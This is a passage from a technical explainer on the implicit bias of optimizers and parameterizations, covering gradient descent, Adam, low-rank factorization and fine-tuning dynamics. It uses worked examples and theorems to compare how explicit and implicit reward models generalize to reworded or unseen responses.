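is small, where $\hat{w}_k$ is now the $k$-th Fourier coefficient of the classifier. At two layers this is the sum of absolute values, and at greater depth it favors a few strong frequencies even more heavily. Gunasekar and colleagues obtain the same penalty on the weights themselves for diagonal networks, which give each input its own chain of weights. With the single training input $(1, 2)$, a two-layer diagonal network would end up pointing along $(0, 1)$ and a fully connected one along $(1, 2)$.

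These theorems assume that training drives the loss to zero and that the weights and gradients settle into fixed directions. For convolutional networks, they guarantee only a stationary point of the penalty, which may not be its minimum.

Another product of layers favors low-rank solutions. In matrix completion, an algorithm is given some entries of a table and has to fill in the rest, such as the ratings customers would give films they haven't seen. The rank of a table is the number of independent patterns needed to build it. If every customer's ratings are a multiple of the same list, the rank is 1. If the algorithm trains each entry directly, the missing entries keep their starting values, because the loss doesn't depend on them. But if it writes the table as a product of two matrices, $W = W_2W_1$, and trains those from small starting values, it tends to find a low-rank table, even when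 the matrices are large enough to express any table. Products of three or more matrices recover low-rank tables more accurately than products of two.

Such results suggest that one could choose a parameterization in order to get a particular bias. Aladrah, Ballarin and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse design of implicit bias by symmetry, stochasticity and holomorphic parametrizations*, did this for weights that should be close to $-1$ or $+1$. They write each weight as

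$$w = \tfrac{1}{2}v(3u^2 - v^2 + 3).$$

Under suitable conditions, the randomness of training on small batches drives $u$ to zero, which leaves $w = \tfrac{1}{2}v(3 - v^2)$. The slope of this curve is zero at $v = \pm 1$, where $w = \pm 1$, so weights that reach these values tend to stay there. In a test of recovering the signs of interactions in a physics model, a model using this formula did about as well as an ordinary one with a tuned explicit penalty.

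### When no norm describes the bias

In every case so far, implicit bias has meant keeping some measure of size small. Many researchers hoped this would hold for deep learning in general, and for matrix factorization they had a candidate, the nuclear norm, which is the sum of a matrix's singular values. Razin and Cohen (2020), in *Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning May Not Be Explainable by Norms*, found a counterexample with only four entries:

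$$W = \begin{pmatrix} z & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The algorithm is given the three numbers and must fill in $z$. Every norm is smallest at some finite value of $z$, and the nuclear norm at $z = 0$. Yet from about half of random starts, gradient flow on a product of matrices sends $z$ to infinity.

The determinant explains why. The determinant of a two-by-two matrix is the product of its diagonal entries minus the product of the other two, which here is $z \cdot 0 - 1 \cdot 1 = -1$ for any $z$. Razin and Cohen proved that the determinant of the trained product never changes sign, so if it starts out positive, the model can never reach a matrix with determinant $-1$. The loss can still get arbitrarily close to zero. When the off-diagonal entries are near 1 and the bottom-right entry is a small positive number $\epsilon$, the determinant stays positive only if $z$ is larger than about $1/\epsilon$.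 As $\epsilon$ shrinks towards its target of 0, $z$ therefore has to grow without limit, and every norm of the matrix grows with it.

Meanwhile, the matrix gets closer to rank 1. Razin and Cohen measure this with the effective rank, which depends on how evenly the sum of the singular values is divided among them. It is 2 at $z = 0$, about 1.06 at $z = 10$, and approaches 1 as $z$ grows further. They conclude that low rank describes the bias better than any norm.

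If the observed zero is replaced by another number, $z$ no longer has to diverge, though it can still end up far from the value that minimizes a given norm. The theorem also covers only starts with a positive determinant. Still, one counterexample is enough to refute a general law, and nonlinear networks supply another. Vardi describes a result showing that, for a single neuron with ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs, no nontrivial function of the weights can predict which fitting solution gradient flow reaches. Gradient flow still approximately minimizes the Euclidean norm in this case, since the solution's norm is at most twice the smallest possible.

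These failures rule out a universal penalty, but the equation for $dw/dt$ above still holds for any differentiable parameterization of a linear predictor, whether or not the endpoint of the path has a simple description.

### The optimizer

Language model developers rarely use plain gradient descent. They often use Adam, which divides each parameter's step by a running average of the size of its recent gradients, so that all parameters move at similar speeds. When $w$ is trained directly from zero on the first example, Adam moves both weights by equal amounts, and they end at $(\tfrac{2}{3}, \tfrac{2}{3})$. Of all the solutions that fit the data, this one has the smallest maximum norm, which is the largest absolute value of any weight. It predicts 0.67 on the input $(1, 0)$, a third answer from the same data.

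Training $u$ and $v$ with Adam leads to the same point. The two $u$'s start equal and take equal steps, as do the two $v$'s, so $w_1$ and $w_2$ stay equal. In this example, changing the optimizer removes the difference between the two parameterizations. The implicit bias depends on both the parameterization and the optimizer, so a theorem about one combination may not hold for another.

Zhang, Zou and Cao (2024), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam on Separable Data*, proved that for logistic loss on separable data, Adam converges to the direction with the largest margin under the maximum norm. With suitable step sizes, it does so in polynomial time, much faster than gradient descent approaches its own limit. Their proof leaves out the stability constant, usually $10^{-8}$, which Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Earlier work that included the constant concluded that Adam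 converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction, as gradient descent does.

Both results are correct, but they describe different stages of training. Fan and Szepesvári (2026), in *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification*, showed that Adam moves toward the maximum-norm solution while gradients are large compared with the constant in its denominator. Once gradients are much smaller than the constant, Adam takes ordinary gradient steps. With step sizes that shrink like $1/\sqrt{t}$, this switch comes after a number of steps proportional to $(\ln 10^8)^2$, or about 340. By then the weight vector is already long, and turning it toward the Euclidean solution takes a number of steps that grows as a power of $10^8$. Few practical runs would get far enough for the theorem about infinite training to describe their solution.

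Batch size can also change which solution Adam finds. In *Implicit Bias of Per-sample Adam on Separable Data*, Baek, Song and Yun (2025) studied Adam with one example per step and without the stability constant. They constructed datasets on which it provably converges to the Euclidean max-margin direction, while Adam on the full dataset converges to the max-margin direction under the maximum norm. For other datasets, the limit depends on the data and may be neither. Plain gradient descent keeps the same max-margin limit for any batch size.

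Step size can also affect which solution gradient descent finds. *Implicit Bias of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent on Deep Linear Diagonal Networks* (2026) extends the regression results from infinitely small steps to finite ones. The solution still minimizes a penalty that depends on the starting point, but the formula shifts that starting point by an amount that depends on the step size and the whole path of training.

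A fair comparison of the two types of reward model must therefore use the same optimizer for both, but the result can still depend on which optimizer that is.

### Does the bias come from the optimizer at all?

Another explanation does not depend on the path gradient descent takes. Some functions correspond to far more parameter settings than others, so a setting picked at random from all those that fit the data would probably implement one of these functions. *Deep lifts* (Madhow and Wang, 2026) studies this random selection for ReLU networks. Nobody could run it on a realistic network, but it is useful as a thought experiment because it has no optimizer whose bias could explain the outcome.

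They proved that such random networks still generalize if a smaller network can explain the data. If the random network has width $W$ and depth $D$, and the smaller one has width $w$ and depth $d$, the share of wrong predictions on new inputs is at most about $wdWD/n$ with $n$ training examples, ignoring logarithmic factors. This is because the small network can be embedded in a large one in a huge number of nearly equivalent ways, and these outnumber the large networks that fit the data but predict badly. A version of the result holds even if some training labels are wrong.

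On this account, parameterization is still central because it determines how many parameter settings lead to each function, but gradient descent may contribute less than the theorems above suggest. The bound is too loose to show whether this is true for reward models. A network of width 2,000 and depth 20 has $WD = 40{,}000$, so with 2,000 preference pairs the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative. The bound also applies to parameters drawn from the whole space, whereas reward models start from a particular pretrained network.

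Measuring the bias of a trained network would avoid much of this theory. Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) propose a way to do this in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*. They assume that the trained network's parameters minimize the training loss plus some unknown penalty. At such a minimum the two gradients cancel, so the penalty's gradient is the negative of the loss gradient, which is easy to compute. They then choose a family of candidate penalties and fit its coefficients to match that gradient.

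The method recovered penalties that Rudoler and colleagues had added to small networks. It also reproduced two effects that theorists had derived, one from stopping linear regression early and one from the size of gradient steps. It did less well on dropout, a technique that switches off random units during training. In networks trained to recognize handwritten digits, a penalty on the squared weights explained only a small part of the leftover gradient. When the researchers replaced dropout with the fitted penalty and retrained, the networks did not match the original test performance. A simple penalty therefore described dropout's effect poorly, even in a network much smaller than a language model.

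Theory for deep nonlinear networks is also incomplete. The best general result applies to homogeneous networks, in which multiplying all parameters by a constant multiplies the output by a fixed power of that constant. Vardi explains that if gradient flow reaches a low enough logistic loss on such a network, its parameters converge to a direction that satisfies the first-order conditions for a maximum margin. That direction may not maximize the margin, even locally. The margin is also measured relative to the size of all the parameters together, and it is hard to work out which functions this favors. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output and are standard in language models, generally break homogeneity. In 2022 Vardi called non-homogeneous networks poorly understood. Aladrah and colleagues cite work from 2025 that extends margin results to some of these networks with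 an exponential loss, but no theorem yet predicts which of two reward models will rank a paraphrase correctly.

### A margin depends on the features

The margin in the max-margin theorem is a distance, so it depends on the features that represent the data. This is true even for a linear model, and it is the consequence of the theorem that matters most for comparing reward models.

Soudry and colleagues give the example of an intercept. Suppose a classifier must separate a negative example at $x = -1$ from a positive one at $x = 5$, using the rule $wx + b > 0$. The usual max-margin method puts the threshold halfway, at 2. But the theorem covers only rules without a separate $b$, so the standard trick is to give every input a second feature that always equals 1 and treat $b$ as its weight. Gradient descent then minimizes $w^2 + b^2$, whereas the usual method minimizes $w^2$ alone. This gives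 $w = 0.5$ and $b = -0.5$, which puts the threshold at 1.

If the constant feature equals 10 instead of 1, the same effective $b$ requires a weight only a tenth as large, and the threshold moves back to 2. The available classifiers, training examples, loss and optimizer are the same in both cases, but the two trained models classify a new input at 1.5 differently because the margin is measured in different feature spaces.

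For a linear reward model, the theorem applies to the differences between the features of the chosen and rejected responses. Two reward models with different features can therefore each converge to a max-margin solution and still rank a new pair of responses in opposite orders.

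## Does this theory describe the fine-tuning of a pretrained language model?

The theory describes fine-tuning well when training barely changes the features the network learned in pretraining. Fine-tuning then resembles gradient descent on a linear model, and the outcome depends on how strongly those features represent meaning and wording. Researchers have seen roughly this behavior in small language models on some tasks. But fine-tuning can also change the features substantially, and then the linear theorems no longer apply directly.

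### Which features count as simple

Neural networks often rely on the simplest feature that predicts the label, even when a more complex one predicts it better. This tendency is called simplicity bias. *The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2020 demonstration by Shah and colleagues, who built datasets with two predictive features. The simple feature could separate the classes with a linear boundary, while the complex one required a nonlinear boundary. Two-layer networks relied heavily on the simple feature even when it was slightly less predictive. Their margins also stayed small after training converged, unlike those of the linear models in the max-margin theorem.

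Whether a linear boundary is enough depends on the coordinates. An explicit reward model puts a linear head on the hidden representation, so a feature is simple for the head if it shifts that representation far in a consistent direction. A feature hard to compute from the text can be simple in this sense, because the pretrained network already computes it.

Suppose training changes only the head, and the hidden representation has one coordinate for whether the basil answer opens with "No" and another for whether the advice would save the plant. In every training pair, the chosen response is ahead by $a$ on the first coordinate and by $b$ on the second. Starting from zero, gradient descent on the Bradley-Terry loss always moves the head along $(a, b)$. Now take a new pair in which the good answer opens with "Yes" and the bad one with "No". The difference between their representations is $(-a,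 b)$, so the good answer's reward is higher by an amount proportional to

$$b^2 - a^2.$$

The head ranks this pair correctly only if $b > a$. In a paraphrase that uses neither opening word, the difference is $(0, b)$, so the head ranks the pair correctly for any positive $b$. But the reward difference shrinks from $a^2 + b^2$ to $b^2$, which is a tenth as large when $a = 3$ and $b = 1$.

### Experiments that set wording against grammar

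Pretraining can change which of two features a network uses, as Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) showed in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They studied RoBERTa, a 2019 language model that learns by filling in masked words. They pretrained twelve versions on 1 million to 1 billion words and compared them with the original, which its developers had trained on about 30 billion.

They then fine-tuned each model on 20 classification tasks that two rules could solve. In one task, every positive example had a main verb ending in "-ing" and contained the word "the", while negative examples had neither. The test sentences had one feature without the other, so the model's answers showed which rule it had learned.

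Nearly all the models could learn either the grammatical or the surface feature when it was the only one available. When both predicted the label, models pretrained on up to 1 billion words mostly used the surface feature. Only the original RoBERTa used the grammatical feature more often, and it still often used the surface feature. Learning to represent a grammatical feature thus took far less text than learning to prefer it. The preference also depended on the surface feature, since most models favored grammar over sentence length but strongly favored capitalization over grammar.

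A few counterexamples could reverse the preference. Warstadt and colleagues replaced a small share of the training examples with sentences that only the grammatical rule classified correctly. Models pretrained on 1 billion words switched to that rule at a share between 0.1% and 0.3%. Those pretrained on 10 or 100 million words switched at between 0.3% and 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never switched completely.

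In *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021) tried to predict this preference from how easily a model can extract each feature. They measured this by minimum description length, the number of bits needed to transmit a feature's labels to someone who has the model's representations. It is low if a classifier learns the feature quickly and accurately.

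One study put linear heads on several pretrained models and fine-tuned them on 20 sets of 2,000 sentences in which a surface cue accompanied grammatical correctness, then added counterexamples until the model classified nearly everything correctly. The easier the grammatical feature was to extract relative to the cue, the fewer counterexamples the model needed. The rank correlation was −0.82 for BERT, −0.67 for T5 and −0.50 for GPT-2. When the grammatical feature was easier to extract than the cue, models learned the right rule without any counterexamples.

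This supports the idea that simplicity depends on the representation, with some reservations. GPT-2 is the closest of these models to current language models, and its correlation was the weakest. Lovering and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not show that extractability was the cause. They trained the whole network when measuring extractability, so their measurements reflect how fast a model learns a feature in isolation and only indirectly how large $a$ and $b$ are. T5 needed more counterexamples than the other models, and they suspect this was because they gave it a new linear head instead of the text output it had learned in pretraining. If so, the difference would be an effect of parameterization, but they did not test this explanation.

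*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) later found that models also prefer features that are easier to extract when they learn from rewards instead of labels. However, a model does not necessarily use a feature that is easy to extract. *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* (2021) found that teaching a model not to rely on cues such as negation words made those cues easier to extract from its representations. *Probing as Quantifying the Inductive Bias of Pre-trained Representations* (2021) found that fastText, an older method that gives each word a fixed vector, has a better inductive bias than BERT for some tasks.

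The experiments from 2020 and 2021 are now mostly of historical interest. They tested grammar in models much smaller than today's, while preference data concern qualities such as whether advice is sound. Warstadt and colleagues expected models to need more pretraining to learn and prefer such higher-level features. Current models get far more, so a preference for meaning is plausible but not established. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (2025) argues that pretrained networks can have entirely different inductive biases from networks trained from scratch. *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026) still lists characterizing these biases as an open problem, and notes that developers match architectures to datasets largely by trial and error.

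### When fine-tuning keeps the features

Some theorems about infinitely long training apply from any starting point, but Vardi points out that the starting point can be crucial when training stops earlier. Fine-tuning is short and starts from a network that already represents a great deal about language. If its parameters $\theta$ stay close to their pretrained values $\theta_0$, the output $f$ is approximately

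$$f(x;\theta) \approx f(x;\theta_0) + \langle \nabla f(x;\theta_0),\, \theta - \theta_0 \rangle.$$

If the gradient also stays nearly constant during training, fine-tuning is in the kernel regime, and the entries of $\nabla f(x;\theta_0)$ are its fixed features. The gradient depends on how the output is computed, so explicit and implicit reward models built on the same network have different features.

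Malladi, Wettig and colleagues tested this description on RoBERTa in *A Kernel-Based View of Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2022), using 14 language tasks with 16 or 64 examples per label. They turned each task into a fill-in-the-blank question. To judge a film review, for example, the model might complete "It was ..." with "great" or "terrible". A linear model on the gradient features performed nearly as well as full fine-tuning on 12 of the tasks, and on 8 of these, fine-tuning itself consistently behaved like such a model.

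Malladi and colleagues used fairly lenient criteria for this and chose the thresholds by hand. The linear approximation only had to recover half of the improvement from fine-tuning. Their training sets were also much smaller than the 2,000 preference pairs in Razin and colleagues' chat experiments.

On some tasks, the linear model trailed fine-tuning by only 3 percentage points with a prompt, but by up to 16 points with a new classification head and no prompt. Malladi and colleagues proved a theorem that helps explain this difference. As the network becomes infinitely wide, fine-tuning with a prompt enters the kernel regime if the pretrained model already solves the task, because the derivative of the loss with respect to the output is then zero from the start.

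A generative reward model could meet this condition if it already gives the right verdict with near certainty. An explicit reward model with a new head can't, because if the head starts at zero, every reward difference is zero and the derivative of the Bradley-Terry loss is $-0.5$ on every pair, however wide the network is. The same is true of an implicit reward model, whose rewards also start at zero. Both types might still behave like linear models in practice, since the theorem's condition is sufficient but not necessary.

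A further difficulty is that the max-margin theorem describes weights that grow forever, while the linear approximation requires them to stay close to their starting values. So the approximation can describe part of a fine-tuning run, but it isn't guaranteed to hold long enough for the weights to approach the max-margin direction.

Many developers save memory with LoRA, which trains a small low-rank update to each weight matrix. Malladi and colleagues proved that LoRA with a high enough rank leaves the inner products between gradient features almost unchanged if ordinary gradient descent is in the kernel regime. In that case, LoRA would not change which solution training favors.

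### When fine-tuning distorts the features

Fine-tuning with a new head can damage good pretrained features, because the backbone changes while the head is still wrong. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) analyzed this in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, using a two-layer linear network.

In a small example of this mechanism, the network predicts $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$, where $v$ is the head and $(b_1, b_2)$ is the backbone. The true target is $x_1 + x_2$ and the pretrained backbone is $(1, 1)$, so the features are already perfect and the right head is $v = 1$. The only training input is $(1, 0)$, with target 1. Since $x_2 = 0$, training never changes $b_2$.

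Training only the head gives $v = 1$ and correct predictions on every input. If training changes every parameter and the head starts at zero, $b_1$ grows along with $v$. Gradient flow keeps $b_1^2 - v^2$ constant, so the parameters end at $v \approx 0.79$ and $b_1 \approx 1.27$. The network fits its training example exactly but predicts 0.79 on the input $(0, 1)$, where the correct answer is 1. If the head starts at 3, $b_1$ shrinks instead, and the network predicts 2.85 on the same input.

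Kumar and colleagues proved a general version for squared error. If the pretrained features are good enough and the test data include directions that the training data lack, full fine-tuning from a random or zero head has a larger error on the test data than training the head alone, even with early stopping. They propose training the head first with the backbone frozen, then fine-tuning everything. In the example, the first stage would already make the head right, so the second would change nothing. They proved that this two-stage method works when the pretrained features are perfect.

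They tested the prediction on image classifiers, with six training datasets and ten shifted test sets. The table gives average accuracy in percent:

| Method | Same distribution | Shifted data |
|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 85.1 | 59.3 |
| Head only | 82.9 | 66.2 |
| Head first, then full fine-tuning | 85.7 | 68.9 |

The accuracy figures agree well with the theory, but the direct evidence for distortion is weaker. On one dataset of animal photographs, fine-tuning moved the features of familiar images only about 13% further than those of shifted images. Full fine-tuning also beat head-only training on the two test sets that most resembled the training data. A paraphrase may be a similarly small shift if the pretrained network represents it much like the original. Distortion therefore seems more relevant to domain shift than to paraphrasing.

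After chat training, the implicit reward models of Razin and colleagues did ten points better than the explicit ones on mathematics and code. Distortion could explain this gap, since explicit models start with a new head and implicit ones do not. But their generative models also keep the pretrained output layer, and they did no better than the explicit ones. This is a reason to doubt the explanation, though it does not rule it out, because the generative models used a different loss. A direct test would be to train the explicit head on a frozen backbone first and see whether the gap closes.

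### What Adam learns

Adam tends to use more features than plain gradient descent. In the linear example with wording and meaning, Adam would increase all the head's weights equally, as it did with two weights. Suppose the representation has one strong wording feature of size 3 and four weak meaning features of size 1, and a test pair reverses the wording feature. The reward difference is proportional to $4 - 9 = -5$ under gradient descent, which ranks the pair incorrectly, and to $4 - 3 = 1$ under Adam, which ranks it correctly.

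However, if meaning is the one strong feature and wording is the four weak ones, Adam gives the wrong answer where gradient descent gives the right one, because Adam favors whichever of the two has many weak features. That could well be wording, since a response contains many tokens.

Vasudeva and colleagues found a related difference in two-layer ReLU networks trained on data in which one class forms a single cluster and the other forms two, so the best boundary is bent. They proved that gradient descent learns a straight boundary from one coordinate, while Adam without momentum uses both coordinates and learns a bent one. The proof assumes unlimited data, a simplified loss and a fixed output layer. In experiments on such data with ordinary Adam and a standard loss, the boundaries differed in the same way, but Adam's accuracy was less than one percentage point higher than gradient descent's.

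The difference between Adam and stochastic gradient descent was larger when a misleading cue was present. Vasudeva and colleagues trained networks to recognize handwritten digits that had a colored patch in the corner, then swapped the colors at test time. Adam reached 86% accuracy and stochastic gradient descent reached 66.6%.

Vasudeva and colleagues also fine-tuned BERT on two text datasets. In one, MultiNLI, the model must decide whether one sentence contradicts another, and negation words such as "no" often accompany contradictions. Adam did better than stochastic gradient descent on the groups of examples in which the cue was most misleading. This is the most relevant result for reward models because it involves a pretrained language model and a wording cue. But they tried two learning rates for Adam and only one for stochastic gradient descent on these datasets, so some of Adam's advantage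 may come from tuning.

### Conditions that favor meaning over wording

The theorems and experiments support different conditions, and none of them concerns a reward model trained on real preference pairs.

| Training favors meaning if ... | Status |
|---|---|
| only a linear head changes, starting from zero, and every training pair differs more in meaning than in wording ($b > a$) | Proved for gradient descent by the calculation above |
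| the model learns the meaningful feature more easily than the cue | Observed by Lovering and colleagues for grammatical features |
| pretraining used enough text | Observed by Warstadt and colleagues for grammatical features in RoBERTa |
| some training examples contradict the cue | Observed in both sets of experiments; the share needed varied widely |
| the head is already close to right when the backbone starts to change, and the pretrained features represent meaning well | Proved by Kumar and colleagues for linear networks with perfect features; observed for shifted images; conjectured for preference data |
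| the optimizer is Adam, and the cue is one strong feature while meaning consists of many weak ones | Proved for the linear example above; conjectured for reward models |
| the reward is a linear function of a current language model's hidden representation | Conjectured; it requires meaning to have a larger effect than wording on that representation |

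## How does one training step change the reward of unseen responses?

In an explicit reward model, a training step raises the reward of an unseen response if that response's hidden representation is more similar to the chosen response's than to the rejected response's. In an implicit reward model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses have in common. A step may therefore not help the model rank reworded versions of the chosen and rejected responses, and it can move their rewards in the wrong direction.

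Razin and colleagues derived both results from the learning dynamics, which describe how a gradient step on one example changes the model's output on another.

### A step on one preference pair

Take a training pair $(x, y^+, y^-)$ and some other prompt and response, $\bar{x}$ and $\bar{y}$. The gradient of the Bradley-Terry loss on the training pair is

$$\nabla \ell = -g\,\big(\nabla r(x,y^+) - \nabla r(x,y^-)\big), \qquad g = \sigma\big(r(x,y^-) - r(x,y^+)\big).$$

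The factor $g$ is 0.5 when the two rewards are equal, and it shrinks towards zero as the chosen response pulls ahead. Gradient descent subtracts $\eta \nabla \ell$ from the parameters, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. For small $\eta$, this changes the reward of $\bar{y}$ by approximately

$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta g\,\big\langle \nabla r(\bar{x},\bar{y}),\; \nabla r(x,y^+) - \nabla r(x,y^-)\big\rangle,$$

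with an error proportional to $\eta^2$. The formula is the same for every type of reward model. The types differ in the gradient of the reward, which depends on the parameterization.

To keep these gradients simple, Razin and colleagues assume a frozen backbone, so training changes only the linear head $\mathbf{u}$ of the explicit model and the unembedding matrix $\mathbf{U}$ of the implicit one. They note that some reward models with a frozen backbone have performed competitively.

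### The explicit model compares hidden representations

The explicit reward is $\langle \mathbf{u}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y}\rangle$, so its gradient with respect to $\mathbf{u}$ is the hidden representation itself. The change in reward is therefore

$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta g\,\big\langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar{x},\bar{y}},\; \mathbf{h}_{x,y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}\big\rangle.$$

This is exact for a step of any size because the reward is linear in $\mathbf{u}$. The response tokens matter only through the hidden representations the backbone computes from them.

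Suppose a prompt asks whether the model agrees with some statement, the chosen answer is "yes" and the rejected answer is "no". Let the hidden representations have two coordinates, with $(1, 0.2)$ for "yes" and $(-1, 0.2)$ for "no". Two answers that never occur in training are "certainly", at $(0.9, 0.3)$, and "nope", at $(-0.8, 0.3)$. The difference between the chosen and rejected representations is $(2, 0)$. With $\eta g = 0.05$, one step has these effects:

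| Answer | Inner product with $(2, 0)$ | Change in reward |
|---|---|---|
| yes | 2.0 | +0.10 |
| no | −2.0 | −0.10 |
| certainly | 1.8 | +0.09 |
| nope | −1.6 | −0.08 |

The rewards of the unseen answers change almost as much as those of the training answers. The second coordinate has no effect because "yes" and "no" have the same value there. This result depends on the backbone placing "certainly" near "yes". If the backbone placed it near "no", the same step would lower the reward of "certainly".

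### The implicit model also compares tokens

The implicit reward is $\beta$ times a sum of log-probabilities, one for each token, minus a reference term that does not change during training. For a token $v$ that follows a context $c$, meaning the prompt and the tokens before $v$, the gradient of the log-probability with respect to $\mathbf{U}$ is

$$\nabla \ln \pi(v|c) = \big(\mathbf{e}_v - \pi(\cdot|c)\big)\,\mathbf{h}_c^{\top},$$

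where $\mathbf{e}_v$ is a vector with a 1 in the position of $v$ and zeros elsewhere, and $\pi(\cdot|c)$ is the vector of next-token probabilities. A step that makes $v$ more likely adds a multiple of $\mathbf{h}_c$ to the row for $v$. It also subtracts a multiple of $\mathbf{h}_c$ from every row in proportion to that token's probability, because the softmax makes the tokens compete.

The inner product of two such gradients is the inner product of the token vectors times the inner product of the hidden representations. Adding up over all pairs of positions gives

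$$\Delta r(\bar{x},\bar{y}) = \eta g \beta^2 \Big( \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^+) \big\langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar{x},\bar{y}_{<k}}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y^+_{<l}} \big\rangle - \sum_{k,l} \rho_{k,l}(y^-) \big\langle \mathbf{h}_{\bar{x},\bar{y}_{<k}}, \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-_{<l}} \big\rangle \Big),$$

again up to an error proportional to $\eta^2$. Here $k$ runs over the tokens of the new response and $l$ over those of the training response. For a training response $v$ (either $y^+$ or $y^-$), the coefficient is

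$$\rho_{k,l}(v) = \mathbb{1}[\bar{y}_k = v_l] - \pi(\bar{y}_k|x,v_{<l}) - \pi(v_l|\bar{x},\bar{y}_{<k}) + \big\langle \pi(\cdot|\bar{x},\bar{y}_{<k}),\, \pi(\cdot|x,v_{<l})\big\rangle.$$

Its first term is 1 if the two tokens are the same and 0 otherwise. The next two terms subtract the probability of each token in the other's context. The last term is larger when the two contexts lead to similar predictions.

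For example, if the model gives three possible next tokens the probabilities 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 in each of two contexts, the last term is $0.16 + 0.16 + 0.04 = 0.36$. If both responses continue with the first token, $\rho = 1 - 0.4 - 0.4 + 0.36 = 0.56$. If one continues with the first token and the other with the second, $\rho = -0.4 - 0.4 + 0.36 = -0.44$.

When the two tokens are the same, the coefficient is never negative, so similar hidden representations raise the reward, as in the explicit model. When the tokens differ, the coefficient can be negative, and then more similar representations lower the reward. The coefficient is most negative when each token would have been likely in the other's place, which is often true of synonyms. For example, "certainly" and "yes" are both likely answers to the same question, so making "yes" more probable takes probability from "certainly".

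The coefficient for two different tokens can be positive. If four tokens have probabilities 0.4, 0.4, 0.1 and 0.1, the coefficient for the two unlikely ones is $-0.1 - 0.1 + 0.34 = 0.14$. Making one unlikely token more probable lowers the probability of the two likely tokens and slightly raises that of the other unlikely token.

The second double sum applies the same coefficients to the rejected response, with the opposite sign. For one-token answers, most of the terms cancel, since $y^+$ and $y^-$ follow the same prompt and therefore the same next-token distribution. What remains is

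$$\rho(y^+) - \rho(y^-) = \mathbb{1}[\bar{y} = y^+] - \mathbb{1}[\bar{y} = y^-] + \pi(y^-|\bar{x}) - \pi(y^+|\bar{x}).$$

If $\bar{y}$ is neither of the training answers, this expression does not depend on $\bar{y}$. For example, when the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.5 and "no" a probability of 0.3, the rewards of "certainly" and "nope" both fall by 0.2 times the same factor, so the difference between them stays at zero. In the explicit model, the same step widened that difference by 0.17.

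### The same regression on different features

With a frozen backbone and one-token answers, both types of reward model are logistic regressions on the same preference pairs. They differ in the features that describe each pair:

$$\phi_{\text{explicit}} = \mathbf{h}_{x,y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}, \qquad \phi_{\text{implicit}} = \beta\,(\mathbf{e}_{y^+} - \mathbf{e}_{y^-})\,\mathbf{h}_x^{\top}.$$

The implicit regression also has a constant offset for each pair, which comes from the reference model.

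The explicit feature is a vector of $D$ numbers, while the implicit feature is a table with one row of $D$ numbers per vocabulary token. Only the rows for the two answers are nonzero. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and $D = 2{,}000$, the explicit model has 2,000 weights to train, while the implicit model has 200 million and uses 4,000 of them for any one pair.

The two features also use different hidden representations. The explicit one uses $\mathbf{h}_{x,y}$, which the backbone computes after processing the answer, while the implicit one uses $\mathbf{h}_x$, which the backbone computes before it. A one-token answer such as "certainly" therefore affects the implicit reward only through its row of the unembedding matrix, not through anything the backbone would compute about its meaning. In a longer response, each token also influences the representations used for later tokens, but the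 final token still affects the reward only through its row.

How much a training pair affects the margin on a new pair depends on the inner product of their features. For the implicit model, this is

$$\beta^2\, \big\langle \mathbf{e}_{y^+} - \mathbf{e}_{y^-},\; \mathbf{e}_{\bar{y}^+} - \mathbf{e}_{\bar{y}^-}\big\rangle\, \big\langle \mathbf{h}_x, \mathbf{h}_{\bar{x}}\big\rangle.$$

The token factor is 2 if the new pair has the same chosen and rejected answers as the training pair, −2 if they are swapped, and 0 if all four tokens differ. Training on "yes" over "no" therefore does not change the margin between "certainly" and "nope", however similar the prompts are.

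### A theorem about unseen tokens

Razin and colleagues turned this observation into a theorem about complete training runs. It assumes a frozen backbone, one-token training responses, and training data that both types of reward model are able to rank perfectly. The step size must be below $2/(B^2 \max\{\beta^2, 1\})$, where $B$ is the length of the longest hidden representation in the training data. The test pairs consist of single tokens that never appear as a response in training. Under these conditions:

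- The training loss of both models goes to zero, and their training accuracy goes to 1.
- The implicit model has an accuracy of exactly 0.5 on the test pairs at every step of training.
- From some step onwards, the explicit model correctly ranks every test pair that $\mathbf{u}^*$ ranks correctly, where $\mathbf{u}^*$ is the max-margin solution for the training differences $\mathbf{h}_{x,y^+} - \mathbf{h}_{x,y^-}$.

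The first part holds because the training data are separable in both feature spaces, so gradient descent with small enough steps drives both logistic losses towards zero.

The result for the implicit model follows from the rows of the table. If a token is never a response in training, its row is zero in every training feature, so the gradient for that row of $\mathbf{U}$ is zero and the row keeps its initial value. The reward difference between two such tokens is

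$$\beta\,\big\langle \mathbf{U}_{\bar{y}^+}(t) - \mathbf{U}_{\bar{y}^-}(t),\, \mathbf{h}_{\bar{x}}\big\rangle - \beta\,\big\langle \mathbf{U}_{\bar{y}^+}(0) - \mathbf{U}_{\bar{y}^-}(0),\, \mathbf{h}_{\bar{x}}\big\rangle = 0,$$

because the softmax denominators cancel and neither row has changed by step $t$. Every test pair is a tie, which counts as half correct. Better hidden representations would not help.

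For the explicit model, the max-margin theorem of Soudry and colleagues implies that $\mathbf{u}$ converges in direction to $\mathbf{u}^*$. If $\mathbf{u}^*$ ranks every pair in a finite test set correctly, then so does any head close enough to it in direction, and training reaches such a head after finitely many steps. In the example, the single training difference $(2, 0)$ gives $\mathbf{u}^* = (0.5, 0)$, which assigns "certainly" a reward of 0.45 and "nope" −0.40.

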